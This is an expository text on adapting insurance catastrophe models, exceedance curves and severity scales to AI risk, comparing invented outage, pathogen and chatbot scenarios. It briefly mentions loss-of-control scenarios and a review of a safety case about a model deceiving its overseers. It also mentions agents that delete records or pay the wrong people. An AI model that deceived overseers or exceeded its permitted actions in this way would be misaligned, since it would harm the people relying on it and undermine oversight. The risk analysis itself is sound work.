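The model starts with a catalogue of simulated events, each with a yearly frequency, a strength and a location or path. For a hurricane, the model also calculates the peak wind speed at every address along its path. Modellers need enough weather records and understanding of physics to judge which storms are plausible and how often each would occur. The Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) stresses that these simulated events, which can number in the hundreds of thousands, are not forecasts.

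The model then needs a list of the exposed property, with the location, construction, age and value of each building. If an insurer knows only the total value in a district, the modeller has to divide it among individual locations by some rule, and a crude rule can place the value of riverside houses on a hill.

Damage functions give the average share of a building's value that a given wind speed or flood depth would destroy. Engineers derive them from past claims and from how structures behave under stress.

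The policy terms determine who pays for the damage. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and similar houses lose an average of 15% of their value at the simulated wind speed, so the average damage is $60,000. If the policy has a $10,000 deductible, the owner pays that amount and the insurer pays the other $50,000, some of which it may recover from a reinsurer.

Models estimate the spread of possible damage as well as the average, because the spread affects how much the insurer pays. If half of these houses escape damage and the others each have $120,000 of damage, average damage is still $60,000, but the insurer pays an average of $55,000 per house because only half of the owners bear a deductible.

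### From events to an exceedance curve

Many models simulate thousands of years by drawing events at random according to their frequencies. In a run of 10,000 years, the 1-in-250-year loss is roughly the 40th worst result. The following example uses three invented events to show the arithmetic.

| Loss | Frequency a year | Frequency of a loss at least this large | About once in | Average loss a year |
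|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.122 | 8 years | $0.1 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.02 | 0.022 | 45 years | $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.002 | 0.002 | 500 years | $0.2 billion |

The average annual loss is $0.5 billion. The 1-in-250-year loss is the smallest amount that the year's largest event has at most a 0.4% chance of exceeding. That amount is $10 billion, because the chance of a loss above $10 billion is 0.2%, while the chance of one above $1 billion is about 2.2%. The 1-in-1,000-year loss, for which the chance must be at most 0.1%, is $100 billion.

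An exceedance curve is an F-N curve with money on the horizontal axis instead of deaths. If it shows frequencies, the area under it is the average annual loss, just as the sum of F(N) is the expected number of deaths per year. Insurers usually plot yearly probabilities instead of frequencies, which makes little difference for rare losses.

Homer and Li (2017) warn in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* that people often confuse two kinds of exceedance curve. The occurrence curve shows the chance that the largest single loss in a year exceeds a given amount, and the aggregate curve shows the chance that the year's total loss does. If the three invented events occur independently, the chance that a single one costs more than $10 billion is 0.20%, but the chance that the year's total exceeds $10 billion is 0.41%, mainly because a $10 billion event and a $1 billion event can happen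 in the same year. The 1-in-250-year loss is therefore $10 billion on the occurrence curve and $11 billion on the aggregate curve. The gap would be much wider for frequent events such as cyberattacks.

"Probable maximum loss" usually means the loss on the occurrence curve at a stated return period. The name is misleading, since the loss is neither probable nor a maximum. Homer and Li add that people also use the term loosely for any large loss, so a figure is of little use without its return period and type of curve.

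A loss at one return period also doesn't measure how large rarer losses are. If the worst invented event cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the 1-in-250-year loss would still be $10 billion. But the tail average (the average loss in the worst 0.4% of years) would rise from $55 billion to $505 billion, and the average annual loss would rise from $0.5 billion to $2.3 billion.

An insurer can reasonably care less about that difference than a government does, because its policies have limits and it can't pay any more once its capital is gone. Rating agencies check whether insurers can survive losses at particular return periods. AM Best, for example, has asked for the 1-in-100-year loss from wind and the 1-in-250-year loss from earthquakes. Victims and taxpayers bear the losses beyond the insurer's capital, so a government assessing AI risk should ask for the tail average too.

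### Verisk's figures for 2026

Verisk sells catastrophe models to insurers. Its *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of the industry's yearly insured property losses from natural catastrophes.

| Yearly total, in billions of dollars | 2021 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 87 | 171 |
| 1 in 20 years | 176 | 309 |
| 1 in 100 years | 285 | 477 |
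| 1 in 250 years | 359 | 606 |

The average nearly doubled in five years. Property values in the countries that Verisk models grew by about 7% a year, which alone would have raised the average from $87 billion to about $122 billion. Much of the remaining $49 billion increase probably comes from new and revised models, so the total increase probably overstates any rise in danger.

Actual insured losses, adjusted for inflation and growth, averaged $139 billion a year over the past five years, well below the modeled average of $171 billion. This doesn't show that the models overestimate losses, because a long-run average includes rare years with losses above $400 billion, and most five-year periods contain none. For the same reason, five years of claims can't confirm the modeled average. The company's catalogue of 100,000 simulated years produces smooth curves, but it doesn't provide as much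 evidence as 100,000 years of observed losses would.

Insurers can survive such losses because the world's regions seldom all have a terrible year together. The 1-in-100-year losses for Asia, Europe, Latin America, North America and Oceania add up to $694 billion, but the worldwide 1-in-100-year loss is only $477 billion. AI may make losses in different regions less independent of each other.

### Terrorism and cyberattacks

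*Catastrophe Models (Property)* (2024), a summary by the US insurance regulators' association NAIC, notes that modelling companies also sell models for terrorism and cyberattacks. Records of both are short, and attackers adapt, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones.

The US government studies terrorism losses without estimating their frequency. After September 11, 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which the government shares the largest losses. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the yearly "data call" that the Treasury has run under this programme since 2016. Officials write a detailed attack scenario, and insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers have had to take part.

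In the scenario for the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, led to estimated losses of more than $240 billion. These exercises estimate the size of a loss but not its probability, so an analyst could place the result on the horizontal axis of an exceedance curve but not on the vertical axis.

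No attack has yet tested these estimates, but the record of nuclear insurance is somewhat encouraging. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very limited data, probably because their engineers inspected the plants. However, serious nuclear accidents have been so rare that this is mostly evidence about smaller ones.

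Models of the same hazard can disagree widely, even for well-recorded disasters. Homer and Li report that Florida's hurricane fund used a weighted average of five models. Cyber modellers have fewer past disasters to correct their estimates against, so their models are likely to disagree at least as much.

The method of averaging models also affects the estimate. Suppose one model gives a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss and another gives a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss. Averaging their 1-in-200-year losses gives $55 billion. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 1% chance of each loss, so the 1-in-200-year loss is $100 billion. An assessor who combines experts' forecasts about AI faces the same choice and should state which average they used.

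The AI model Claude Mythos recently raised the question of how quickly a cyber model can go out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CyberCube, a company that sells cyber models, checked how much sudden change its own model already allowed for in *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026). It expressed this as a rise in the year's loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) above what insurers had planned for.

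| Rise in the loss ratio | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 25% |
| 20 percentage points | 10% |
| 30 percentage points | Low single digits |

A rise of 30 points occurred in 2019, when ransomware spread rapidly, but this is only weak evidence about the model. If the true chance were 3% a year, there would be a 26% chance of at least one such rise in a decade, so one occurrence is consistent with this estimate and many others. The figures come from the model's existing settings and are not a new estimate of the danger from Mythos. The model also has a "High" mode with more frequent attacks. CyberCube thought the conditions for that mode might now apply but gave no probability that they did.

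### Applying the four parts to AI

A model of AI catastrophes would need the same four parts as a hurricane model, and each is incomplete.

| Part | Hurricane | Failure or misuse of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Storm tracks based on weather records | Attacks, faulty updates and loss of control, mostly without precedent |
| Exposure | Addresses, construction and value | Which organisations use which model, and for what |
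| Damage functions | Share of value lost at each wind speed | No accepted scale of severity |
| Policy terms | Established wording | Often silent about AI, or in dispute |

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), concentrates on the events. It sorts them into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only observed events implicitly assumes that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible. In the invented example, leaving out the $100 billion event would lower the estimated average annual loss from $0.5 billion to $0.3 billion and the estimated 1-in-1,000-year loss from $100 billion to $10 billion.

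The proposal is to pair people who write scenarios with insurance underwriters and repeat the following steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the loss it would cause.
3. They also update their estimates using real events.
4. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate, then writes another story.

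In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write these stories to work independently of the underwriters who price them, and they expect the pricing to curb both exaggerated fears and complacency.

Underwriters may find a scenario's probability much harder to estimate than its loss. The probability of a nerve-agent attack on 20 particular subway cars on one February morning is practically zero, so the model should use the frequency of all attacks that would do similar damage. Someone has to decide how broadly to define that group. If another scenario covers chemical attacks on public transport in general, adding the two frequencies would count some attacks twice. Vivid detail can also make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail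 lowers its probability.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose that the US government run a data call for AI catastrophes, modelled on the one for terrorism. They argue that private exercises are too small. In 2023, 57 underwriting firms took part in a scenario exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, while estimates suggest more than 700 companies took part in the government's terrorism data call in 2017. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

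They acknowledge that AI disasters might be global or trigger one another, while the data call covers only a limited set of questions about one attack. Even so, the exercise seems worth the small effort. It would show which losses insurers know how to estimate and how much their estimates differ. Producing an exceedance curve would also require estimates of frequency.

### Exposure to a shared foundation model

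A foundation model is a large AI model on which many companies build their products. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of business use of these models. A faulty update from one of them could therefore cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. Claims average $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the 1-in-250-year loss is only about $190 million, because the chance that more than 19 companies have a failure in the same year is less than 1 in 250.

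Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a foundation model they all use. Each company has a 0.5% chance of a failure of its own, and there is a 0.5% chance that the shared model fails and all 1,000 companies suffer the loss. Average annual claims are still about $100 million, but the 1-in-250-year loss is now at least $10 billion, more than 50 times as high. The insurer would need far more capital to sell the same policies, which the average annual loss alone would not show.

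This example overstates the problem in one respect, because real customers would not all suffer the full loss. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps in an outage but helps much less if a model gives subtly wrong answers for weeks before anyone notices.

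Companies can also suffer losses together without using the same AI model. They may depend on the same cloud provider, since three companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. One court ruling could make many developers liable for the same kind of harm. Agents from different companies could react to one another in a spiral, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes.

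To estimate these risks, modellers would need to know which companies depend on which AI models, cloud services and tools, but nobody tracks this systematically. They would also need a measure of severity. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hurricane comes from outside the insured companies and has a measurable strength, while a faulty foundation model has no obvious equivalent of wind speed. Modellers might use the length of an outage for some failures. If an agent deletes records or pays the wrong people, losses would depend more on what each company had allowed it to do.

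### Policies that cover, exclude or ignore AI

Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses. They found a public position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of these and excluded it in 19.7%. The other 27.5% were "silent", meaning the policy neither clearly mentioned the threat nor ruled it out.

The share of covered threats is an upper limit, because it is based largely on marketing material rather than signed contracts. It also reflects the number of combinations covered, not the amount of money. Several insurers cover false statements by chatbots, leaked data and copyright claims, but no product in the study covers the combined losses when a foundation model's failure affects many insurers' customers.

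Older policies may carry much more AI risk than the new products. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026. This means that cyber or professional liability policies might pay for an agent's mistake even though nobody priced that risk, much as property policies paid for NotPetya. Insurers are now adding exclusions. Verisk, which also writes standard policy wording, introduced generative AI exclusions that US insurers could use from January 2026.

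The range of policies on sale is a poor guide to the harms that occur. In a follow-up study, Leung and colleagues compared policies with 3,054 publicly reported incidents. They found seven products or endorsements covering model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, but no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift policies may still be needed, because drift happens quietly and public reports probably miss it. But the mismatch shows that a measure of AI harm based on insured losses would partly reflect insurers' choices about what to cover. If every insurer excluded deepfake fraud, insured losses from it would fall to zero even if the fraud continued at the same rate.

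### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could, with some strain, bear an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but not much more. Insurers are supposed to withstand far larger losses from natural catastrophes, for which Verisk's 1-in-100-year total is $477 billion, but they have spread that risk across regions and hazards and have modelled it for decades. The AI estimate is a judgement about how much capital insurers would commit to a risk they can't yet model, so the limit could change.

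Current AI policies are far smaller, typically with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, think coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. They call for catastrophe scenarios with 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year losses, which would at least let insurers compare their assumptions.

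A large AI failure could also cut the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrive, which a hurricane rarely does. Technology companies make up much of the stock market, so a collapse of confidence in AI might bring down share prices.

The American system for nuclear accidents shows how larger losses could be divided. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry shares about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. In a $100 billion accident, the government would be responsible for about $86.5 billion. AI developers could form a similar mutual insurer, owned by its members, which would give each a reason to monitor the others' safety.

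Investors could also take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest but let the insurer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. Leung and colleagues note that there is no accepted trigger for an AI bond. A bond triggered by the length of an outage, for example, might pay the insurer nothing after a short failure that did enormous damage.

None of these arrangements can cover every AI scenario. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone, over 16 times Verisk's 1-in-250-year loss for the whole world. Human extinction could not be insured at all, because nobody would be left to pay or collect a claim.

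### Losses that never become claims

Verisk estimates that insurance covers about 38% of the economic losses from natural catastrophes, including 53% in North America and 14% in Asia. As a result, North America's average insured loss is about 12 times Asia's, although its average economic loss is only about three times as large. A catastrophe model of AI harm built from insurers' data would have the same bias towards rich countries and large companies.

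A modeller can partly correct this by leaving out the policy terms and adding up all the damage. Verisk's average then rises from $171 billion to more than $450 billion. However, Verisk gets the larger figure by scaling up insured losses, and it says the insured share is considerably uncertain.

Insured loss figures also leave out most deaths. A property model of the 2025 Texas floods would record the damaged houses but none of the deaths. Deaths appear in insurance figures only through life insurance, workers' compensation or lawsuits, and only as the amounts paid. In one of the Treasury's terrorism scenarios, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The Treasury asked insurers for property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs, but not for the costs of illness among residents who were not at work.

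Even studies that price deaths can give them little weight. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of $14 billion for the lives lost on September 11 and $42 billion for the property. Nearly 3,000 people were killed, so the first figure comes to less than $5 million per person, under half the value of a statistical life that US agencies use. A modeller could avoid pricing deaths by replacing the property damage functions with estimates of the number of people killed. The model would then produce an ordinary F-N curve.

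Some harms have no claimant. If a chatbot makes a user slightly more anxious, the user has no insurance policy that covers the harm and would struggle to prove the cause in court. Citizens can't file an insurance claim over a manipulated election. Better exposure data would not bring either loss into the model, because neither has a price or a policy that covers it.

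## Measuring the same AI scenarios with every tool

Three invented scenarios can show how much a ranking of AI risks depends on the tool. The figures are illustrations, not estimates.

- Scenario A is a cloud outage. About once in 20 years, a faulty AI agent shuts down a large cloud provider. Twenty hospital patients die and lose 40 years of life each. The outage costs $20 billion, of which insurers pay $3 billion.
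- Scenario B is a pathogen release. About once in 10,000 years, someone uses a model's help to release a pathogen that kills 200,000 people, who lose 30 years of life each. It costs $500 billion, of which insurers pay $50 billion.
- Scenario C is chatbot harm, which happens every year. A chatbot makes 500,000 people ill for six months with a disability weight of 0.15, about that of mild depression. It also causes 50 separate deaths, at 45 years of life each. The cost is $0.4 billion, of which insurers pay $0.02 billion.

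| Illustrative result | A: outage | B: pathogen | C: chatbot | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 20 | 50 | C |
| Times over the British line, extended | 100 | 2,000 | not on the curve | B |
| Times over the Dutch line, extended | 20,000 | 4 billion | not on the curve | B |
| DALYs a year | 40 | 600 | 39,750 | C |
| Average economic loss a year | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.4 billion | A |
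| Average insured loss a year | $0.15 billion | $0.005 billion | $0.02 billion | A |
| 1-in-250-year economic loss | $20 billion | $0 | $0.4 billion | A |

The pathogen ranks first against the limit lines, the chatbot ranks first in DALYs, and the outage ranks first in money. Both limit lines come from single industrial sites, so the ratios are useful only for comparing the scenarios with each other.

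### Why the rankings differ

The outage has the highest average financial loss because it is expensive and fairly common. Counting its deaths at $10 million each would add only $10 million a year to an average loss of $1 billion. Ranking the scenarios by insured losses gives the same order, but the outage's lead over the chatbot grows from 2.5 times to 7.5 times because insurers pay 15% of the outage's cost and only 5% of the chatbot's.

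The 1-in-250-year loss for B is zero because the yearly chance of a release, 0.01%, is below the 0.4% cut-off.

B ranks first against the limit lines because its frequency is 10⁻⁴ a year, while the extended British line allows 200,000 deaths at a frequency of only 5×10⁻⁸ a year. C is missing because its 50 victims die one at a time and the curve here starts at ten deaths. C ranks first on DALYs mainly because of illness, which accounts for 94% of its total. The other tools include illness only through its cost.

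C is worse than B on expected deaths, DALYs and average cost, so it ranks above B under any exchange rate between lives, health and money. B can rank first only if deaths count for more when they happen together, but a small extra weight is enough. If an event that kills N people scores N^α, B overtakes C on deaths once α exceeds about 1.08. With α at 2, B scores 4 million and C scores 50.

Whether A or C ranks as worse does depend on the price put on a year of healthy life. A costs $0.6 billion a year more, while C causes the loss of about 39,700 more healthy years, so C is worse if a healthy year is worth more than about $15,000. Even the lowest wellbeing value in the British Treasury's range implies about £70,000 per healthy year, so anyone who ranks A as worse has either valued health far below that or left it out.

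### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | New result | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The British line starts at one death instead of ten | C is 5,000 times over | C replaces B |
| B happens once in 1,000 years | 200 deaths, 6,000 DALYs, $0.5 billion a year | B leads on deaths, but not on DALYs or money |
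| The chatbot caused only 5% of C's illness and deaths | 2.5 deaths, about 2,000 DALYs a year | B leads on deaths; C still leads on DALYs |
| C's illness gets a weight of 0 | 2,250 DALYs a year | C still leads on DALYs |
| Competitors gain two-thirds of what A's victims lose | $0.33 billion a year | C leads on economic loss |
| B's victims lose 60 years each | 1,200 DALYs a year | None |
| The return period is 20,000 years instead of 250 | $500 billion for B | B replaces A |

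C's lead on DALYs is the hardest to overturn. C would fall below B only if the chatbot were responsible for less than 1.5% of the harm, or if the pathogen release were 66 times more frequent. B would take the lead on deaths if it were only two and a half times more frequent. An assessor with money for one study should probably spend it on the frequency of B or the chatbot's share of C. Better data on the ages of B's victims would change the total but not the order.

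Someone could produce two of the reversals without new evidence, by moving the start of the limit line or choosing another return period. An assessor should therefore set the line's starting point and the return period before seeing the results.

### From a model's abilities to yearly damage

Real assessments have to estimate the inputs that these scenarios assume. The most detailed general procedure has six steps and comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit.

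1. Choose scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists gave 560 combinations, which the researchers cut to a manageable set using past incidents and expert advice.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each stage succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these without AI.
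4. Pick measurable signs of a model's ability, usually tasks from published benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could do tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts use a version of the Delphi method.
6. Combine the estimates by drawing random values from the experts' ranges many times.

The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $5 billion of cyber damage a year", which is one point on an exceedance curve. The unit of harm depends on the kind of risk. Murray and colleagues used dollars for cyberattacks and left the unit open for other domains.

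Building a single risk model this way can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question, and few people do. The researchers therefore also tried using a language model to play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of how much a capable model would help attackers were higher than those of the human experts.

They tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that the process catches large errors, but the test involved only one expert and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

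The method has a more serious weakness for scenario B, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average rather than the full spread of outcomes. If a few extreme events cause most of the harm, the total is probably too low. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Scenario C arguably involves this kind of harm, and if so, the method would leave out the scenario with the most DALYs.

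There is no agreed standard method yet. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what counts as state of the art.

### One attempt at common thresholds, with three units

Companies word their danger thresholds so differently that outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into expected harm, using the formula

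additional harm = (attempts × probability of success × harm per success) with AI − the same product without AI.

For cyberattacks, they divided the estimated $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage among ten types of attack. For phishing, for example, they started with 80 million attempts a year and assumed that AI adds 20% more, that 12% of the extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $10,000, which gives $19.2 billion. The total for all ten types was $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone could buy access to it.

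In one test, that model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Yet this ability accounts for only about $18 billion of the total. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion, mostly through phishing, fraud and common malware. Anterola and colleagues call the figures illustrative, and small changes to the assumptions change them a lot. For example, the phishing calculation counts only extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of existing attempts from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion.

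The estimate also depends on who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Added cyber damage a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a paid service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion |

The differences between these rows come from the researchers' assumptions rather than measurements. Their firmest conclusion is that open access would add more than $1 billion a year in damage. This holds even if total cybercrime damage is only $100 billion, and even if better AI defences cancelled all the added phishing, fraud and common malware. However, $1 billion is California's threshold for a single incident, and most of the $67.9 billion comes from millions of small crimes. The researchers acknowledge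 this and use the legal figure only as a reference point.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues switched from dollars to casualties to avoid putting a disputed price on life. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, but could not put numbers on them. There is no useful record of sophisticated attempts, and existing tests measure knowledge and planning much better than laboratory work or the release itself. In Anthropic's trials, the benefit of using its models rose from 1.82 times to 1.97 times between two versions, then seemed to fall slightly with a later one, but the trials were so small that chance could explain the changes. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin for a numerical threshold, and they declined to supply the kind of figure Scenario B uses, a frequency of once in 10,000 years.

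The paper's third subject, AI that speeds up AI research, has no unit of harm. The proposed threshold is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. The paper therefore sets thresholds in dollars, casualties and speed, with no way to decide whether crossing one is worse than crossing another.

### Testing the Harm Severity Levels

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts different harms on one scale of six Harm Severity Levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". It sets the death toll for each level with a formula, then converts the tolls into equivalent amounts of other harms.

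The formula multiplies successive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The first level ends at 21 deaths, the second at 21 × 34 = 714 and the third at 714 × 55 = 39,270. The researchers then rounded these limits. The levels get wider as they rise, and the fifth covers 3.5 million to 500 million deaths. The researchers wanted the steps to reflect how harm can cascade through society, but they chose this series for convenience.

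Dividing the columns by the number of deaths tests whether the levels are consistent.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Damage per death | People out of work for a year, at least | Jobs per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 | 286 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million | 300 |
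| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | most people can't earn a living | – |

The first three levels are consistent, at about $10 million or 300 lost jobs per death. The level 4 damage figure is probably a misprint for $400 billion. Hurricane Katrina, which the researchers list as an example of level 3, cost more than $100 billion and would be at level 4 under the printed figure. The 15,000 jobs at level 5 must also be a mistake, because 300 jobs per death would give about a billion, and the printed figure would put an AI system that put 20,000 people out of work on the same level as the Second World War.

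A better explanation for the drop at level 6 is that financial losses can't keep up with deaths at that scale, because there isn't enough wealth to lose. At $10 million a death, 500 million deaths would equal $5,000 trillion, about ten times everything the world's households own. The same limit applies to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which uses economic impact as a stand-in for severity when it compares 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Its most severe category is human extinction.

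The exchange rate between jobs and deaths is fairly reasonable. By the life-satisfaction figures in the section on harms other than ill health, a year of unemployment is about as bad as losing a tenth of a healthy year. Three hundred years of unemployment are then about as bad as losing 30 healthy years, or roughly one death in middle age.

Wisakanto and colleagues rank risks with a grid that combines the severity level and a likelihood band into a score from 0 to 9. The scores roughly follow expected deaths, so they give large disasters little extra weight. The table applies the grid to the three scenarios over one year, using deaths or damage, whichever gives the higher severity.

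| | Severity level | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | 3, because of the $20 billion loss | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 |
| B: pathogen | 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| C: chatbot | 2 | 1 in 10 or more | 5 |

A comes first, but the order could easily change. B is exactly on the boundary between two likelihood bands, and a slightly lower frequency would cut its score to 4. C scores only 5 because the levels have no column for illness. If the assessor converted C's lost healthy years into dollars at $250,000 each, the damage would be about $10 billion. That would raise C to level 3 and its score to 7, the highest of the three.

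Other shared scales imply very different prices for a death. The top level in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion. That works out to about $100,000 a death, a hundredth of the usual rate in the Harm Severity Levels. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also qualify, even in a future that was going well for most people. Scenario A's cost of $20 billion doesn't fit the scale because it falls in the gap between the top two levels.

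Even people checking a company's safety claims may have to decide for themselves what counts as severe harm. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) had to judge an argument that a model could not cause severe harm by deceiving its overseers. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" for them, so they looked at New York's law and a British government scale and set the threshold at more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Scenario A would meet this threshold only because of its economic cost.

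### A single score or a short table

A single score applies the same exchange rates to every risk, which people comparing several columns by eye may not do. If a healthy year is valued at $250,000 and the economic losses don't already include the value of health, scenario A costs about $1 billion a year, B $0.2 billion and C $10.3 billion. Anyone who thinks this ranking is wrong can say which exchange rate they would change.

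But a manager who sees only "C: $10.3 billion" can't tell that about $9.4 billion of it is a price put on mild depression, or that B might kill 200,000 people at once. Although Wisakanto and colleagues use a 0-to-9 grid, they argue against reducing a whole AI system to one number because this hides how the risks differ and interact. They instead group scenarios under headings such as public health and critical infrastructure.

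*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) avoids exchange rates between harms by comparing them with Gini indices, which economists usually use to measure inequality. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms scored highest in a database of AI incidents. But the scores measure how concentrated the harm is, not how much of it there is, so they can't show whether an outage is worse than an epidemic of depression.

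For most decisions, a table with four columns is the better choice.

| | Expected deaths a year | DALYs a year | Average economic loss a year | Largest event and its frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | 1 | 40 | $1 billion | 20 deaths, once in 20 years |
| B: pathogen | 20 | 600 | $0.05 billion | 200,000 deaths, once in 10,000 years |
| C: chatbot | 50 | 39,750 | $0.4 billion | 1 death, 50 times a year |

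Adding the columns together would count deaths twice, because DALYs already include them. Each figure also needs a range. For B, a tenfold range in either direction would run from 2 to 200 expected deaths, which includes C's 50.

The assessor can also note the prices and weights at which the order changes. For these scenarios, the note could read: "C is worse than A if a healthy year is worth more than $15,000. B is worse than C only if we give extra weight to deaths that happen together." The decision-maker can then answer two specific questions instead of accepting or rejecting a total. With 30 risks instead of three, such notes would be unmanageable, and a score would be useful for a first sorting as long as the table stayed attached.

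Some events may not belong in the same trade-off as the rest. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine firm requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for other events. An AI regulator could set a maximum frequency for events like B, whatever the other columns contain, and use the table to divide the remaining budget. Checking that a developer stayed within the maximum would be as hard as checking the frequency of any other very rare event.

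The size of a risk also doesn't determine where additional money should be spent. Suppose $10 million could pay for either screening that halves the frequency of B or a change to the chatbot that removes 0.1% of the harm in C. The screening would prevent ten expected deaths and 300 DALYs a year. The chatbot change would prevent only about 40 DALYs a year, even though C causes far more DALYs than B.
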